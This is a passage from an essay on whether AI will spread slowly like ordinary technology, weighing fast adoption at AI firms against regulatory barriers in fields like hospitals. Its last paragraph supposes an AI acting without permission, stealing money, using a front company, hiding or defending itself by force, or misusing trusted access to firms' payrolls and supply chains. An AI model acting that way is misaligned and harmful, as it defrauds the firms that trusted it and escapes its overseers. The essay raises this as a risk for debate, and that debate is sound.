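The best evidence against their view comes from organizations that want to change and face few outside obstacles. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times, and METR attributes most of the company's faster progress to AI. If other firms can work like this, the economy can change even if slow organizations don't adapt, because faster ones can replace them, much as Patel expects.

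AI can also do some of the work of adapting. Electric motors couldn't help factory owners redesign their factories, but an AI can rewrite a company's software, train its staff and draft its applications to regulators. This is a stronger objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay than the one that opens *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a long reply to it. The reply attributes the essay's popularity to wishful thinking, which doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

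Still, an AI company is about the easiest place for AI to be useful. Its product is software, it can test most changes within hours or days, and its managers are eager to use its models. A new hospital run largely by AI would need licences, patients and somewhere to build. Automated firms therefore threaten slow organizations most in digital work with little regulation, and much less where a newcomer needs the same permits and equipment as everyone else.

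Institutions offer less protection against an AI that acts without their permission. It could steal money or act through a front company without waiting for anyone to adopt it, but it would have to stay hidden or defend itself by force. An AI that thousands of firms already trusted with their payrolls and supply chains could misuse that access without having to break in. While adoption is slow, fewer firms give AI such access.
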